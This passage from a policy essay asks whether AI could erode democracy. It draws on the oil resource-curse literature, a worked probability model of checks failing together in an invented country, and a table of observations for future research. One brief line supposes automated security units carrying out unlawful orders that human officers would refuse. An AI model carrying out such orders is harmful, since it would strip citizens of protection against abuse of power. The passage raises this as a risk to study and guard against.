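Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to the statistics behind the whole theory. Because lasting, hard-to-measure differences between countries could make some of them both reliant on oil and undemocratic, Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of the 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. It tended to rise in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no "resource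 curse".

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that oil countries had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but much more slowly than countries without oil. Comparing each oil country only with its own past hides that gap. The long period also mixes two eras, since no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918.

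| Period | How often countries became democracies |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Oil producers and other countries at almost the same rate |
| After 1980, counting producers of at least $100 per person | Other countries at more than twice the rate of oil producers |
| After 1980, counting producers of at least $500 per person | Other countries at about five times the rate of oil producers |

Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. They cite an estimate that the governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross suspect that oil-rich autocracies crossed a "critical threshold" of financial power that let them survive the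 later wave of democratization, but say they cannot prove it.

The size of oil income's effect on democracy is uncertain. In one model, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Because the estimate depends so much on the starting date, it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

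Researchers continued to disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In his 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross cited an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that it does. He also argued that bad government tends to discourage oil exploration, so dictatorship is unlikely to lead to more oil production. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argued that any curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They noted that Latin America's oil producers became democratic and thought oil may have helped some new democracies last.

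### What oil suggests about AI

The strongest findings about oil link it to autocracies staying autocratic, and the evidence that it destroys existing democracies is much weaker. Ross's review describes studies in which oil stabilises democracies, others in which it has no such effect, and a few in which the result depends on a country's wealth and institutions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Venezuela was a democracy funded by oil for decades before Hugo Chávez took office.

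If AI income works like oil income, it may do more to prevent recovery from a democratic breakdown than to cause one. An autocrat who could pay his supporters without taxing anyone else might stay in power longer, so fewer countries would return to democracy soon after a breakdown.

Oil states could also be too mild a test of AI's effects, because they still need people to run their ministries and fill their armies, and their rulers still fear revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, but Oman greatly expanded its public services while a small circle around Equatorial Guinea's president kept most of the money. One explanation is that Oman's rulers had faced an armed rebellion and wanted to prevent another. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could reduce rulers' fear of revolt, which oil money alone does not do.

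AI may not give governments a windfall. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European countries that tax wages more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, but the deficit still grows because income moves from workers to owners of capital, who pay less tax on it. Automating more of the public sector increases fiscal pressure in all but two of the EU's 27 members. If foreigners own all the new capital, the pressure rises even when governments don't expand public services.

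The model leaves out job losses, which would probably make the deficit larger, and new taxes, which could shrink it. Under current rules, a European government would resemble the government of an oil-producing country before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil in that period. But a shortage of money causes other problems, and the government might come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue.

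*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and recommends introducing it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The revenue could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also give the state an income that does not depend on their work. In Andersen and Ross's account, oil became harmful to democracy when governments gained that kind of income. The oil evidence suggests that a token tax would be safer in a country whose voters and courts can already control how the government spends the revenue.

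### Checks that fail together

Democracies have mostly broken down one at a time. Even the 44 countries in decline in 2025 had different leaders, courts and constitutions, so a failure in one did not directly disable the checks in another. AI could change this, because a few companies supply the same systems to many countries, and several institutions within one country may use the same system. Kasirzadeh worries about failures that spread between interdependent systems, and sharing an AI system is one way they could spread.

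Suppose Corvia, the invented country from earlier sections, has five checks on its president: a court, a legislature, an audit office, a press and an election commission. Suppose also that each check fails in 10 percent of crises. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1^5, or in one crisis in 100,000.

Now suppose all five rely on the same AI system to find and assess evidence. The system fails in 5 percent of crises, and when it does, each check fails 80 percent of the time. Otherwise each check still fails 10 percent of the time. The two failure rates are now:

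Each check: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 13.5 percent

All five together: 0.95 × 0.10⁵ + 0.05 × 0.80⁵ ≈ 1.6 percent

Each check's failure rate rises only from 10 to 13.5 percent, but all five fail together in one crisis in 61, about 1,600 times as often as before. Scores that rate each institution separately would barely change. An observer would need to see several hundred crises to be confident that one check's failure rate had risen.

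The scores could even improve. If the shared AI system also makes each institution better at its job, so that each institution fails only 5 percent of the time when the system works, each institution's overall failure rate drops to 8.75 percent. All five still fail together 1.6 percent of the time, because nearly all of that risk comes from crises in which the shared system fails.

Two checks failing at once is an earlier warning sign. Any two particular checks failed together in 1 percent of crises before Corvia adopted the system, and in about 4 percent afterwards. Corvia could also keep one check off the system. If the audit office used its own staff and still failed 10 percent of the time, the chance that all five fail would drop from 1.6 percent to about 0.2 percent.

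Real checks are not independent even without AI. Judges, legislators and election officials may belong to the same party or fear the same president. One in 100,000 is therefore far too optimistic as a starting point, and a shared AI system would add less to the risk than it does in Corvia. Nobody knows the true values for the 5 and 80 percent figures either. The calculation shows that serious erosion could barely show up in scores for single institutions, but not that this is happening.

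### Elections and the pace of change

Voters usually get a chance to remove a government every four or five years. A leader who moves quickly can do a lot of damage before the next election, as American democracy scores showed in 2025. AI adoption could be faster still, since many agencies can buy the same system in the same year without a new law.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect regulation to fall behind. Employers have to follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance for human workers, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. This gives employers a reason to replace workers before legislators act.

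But institutions can act before an election. South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law less than three hours after the president declared it, while the Council of Europe took twelve years to open its monitoring procedure on Orbán's Hungary. South Korea faced a single obvious act, and the constitution gave parliament a procedure for ending it. Hungary's government instead made many changes that looked lawful. The speed of AI may therefore matter less than whether it causes an event that someone has the power and a clear reason to stop. For example, an unlawful debt notice gives its recipient grounds to sue, but the slow loss of experienced auditors gives no one such grounds.

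Adoption may also be slower than this argument assumes. If it takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters will have several elections in which to respond.

### Why a sceptic might expect recovery

A sceptic can point to the high rate of U-turns in the last thirty years and to Orbán's defeat after sixteen years in office. People have repeatedly overestimated how secure governments like his were, and predictions about AI could contain the same error.

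AI can also strengthen checks. An audit office could examine every government payment instead of a sample, and a small newspaper could search thousands of leaked documents. These uses would help most where courts still protect the people who expose wrongdoing. In Corvia, better tools leave the joint risk unchanged unless the checks use different systems.

The argument from past recoveries is strong for the near future, while governments still depend on people to collect taxes, run elections and carry weapons. It becomes weaker as machines do more of this work, because people were doing it in every recovery on record. The lack of evidence from automated governments also weakens confident predictions of permanent loss. If no past government could do without its people, the record cannot show that citizens lose their rights when a government can. Oil states provide the best available substitute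 for that evidence, and their history does not suggest that established democracies usually fail when the state finds another source of income.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Some future observations would fit one account much better than the other.

| What to observe | If AI weakens checks in a new way | If past backsliding is still a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| Where checks weaken | In countries that use AI heavily, even without a leader who attacks institutions | Mainly where leaders attack institutions, whatever their use of AI |
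| What happens after a change of government | Automated agencies stay weak although the new government wants to restore them | They recover about as quickly as agencies that never automated |
| How forces respond to unlawful orders | Automated units carry out orders that people have tended to refuse | People still have to approve such orders, and some refuse |
| When failures happen | Several countries have similar failures soon after a fault or change in a shared system | Failures follow each country's own elections and crises |
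| How failures combine | Checks fail together more often than before, even if each looks healthy | Joint failures are no more common than before |
| What governments do with AI revenue | Those that rely on it cut rights or services faster than similar governments | It has no more effect than other taxes |

Researchers could begin with the first two rows. Agencies within the same country automate at different times, so researchers could compare them before and after adoption under the same government and constitution. For an audit office, they might measure how often it finds unlawful spending and whether ministers then correct it. They would also need to know whether the agency was losing staff or independence before it bought the software.

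Refusals are harder to study, since most leave no public record. We know about the South Korean officers because parliament and the courts questioned them afterwards. Investigators will learn whether an automated system rejected or carried out an unlawful order only if the system keeps logs that the government cannot erase. Legislatures could require such logs before security forces adopt automated systems.

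Joint failures will probably be too rare to count in any one country. Researchers could instead test for them in exercises, for example by switching off a shared system without warning and seeing which institutions can still do their work. This could replace the guesses in Corvia's calculation with measured failure rates, though it would not show how officials behave under political pressure.
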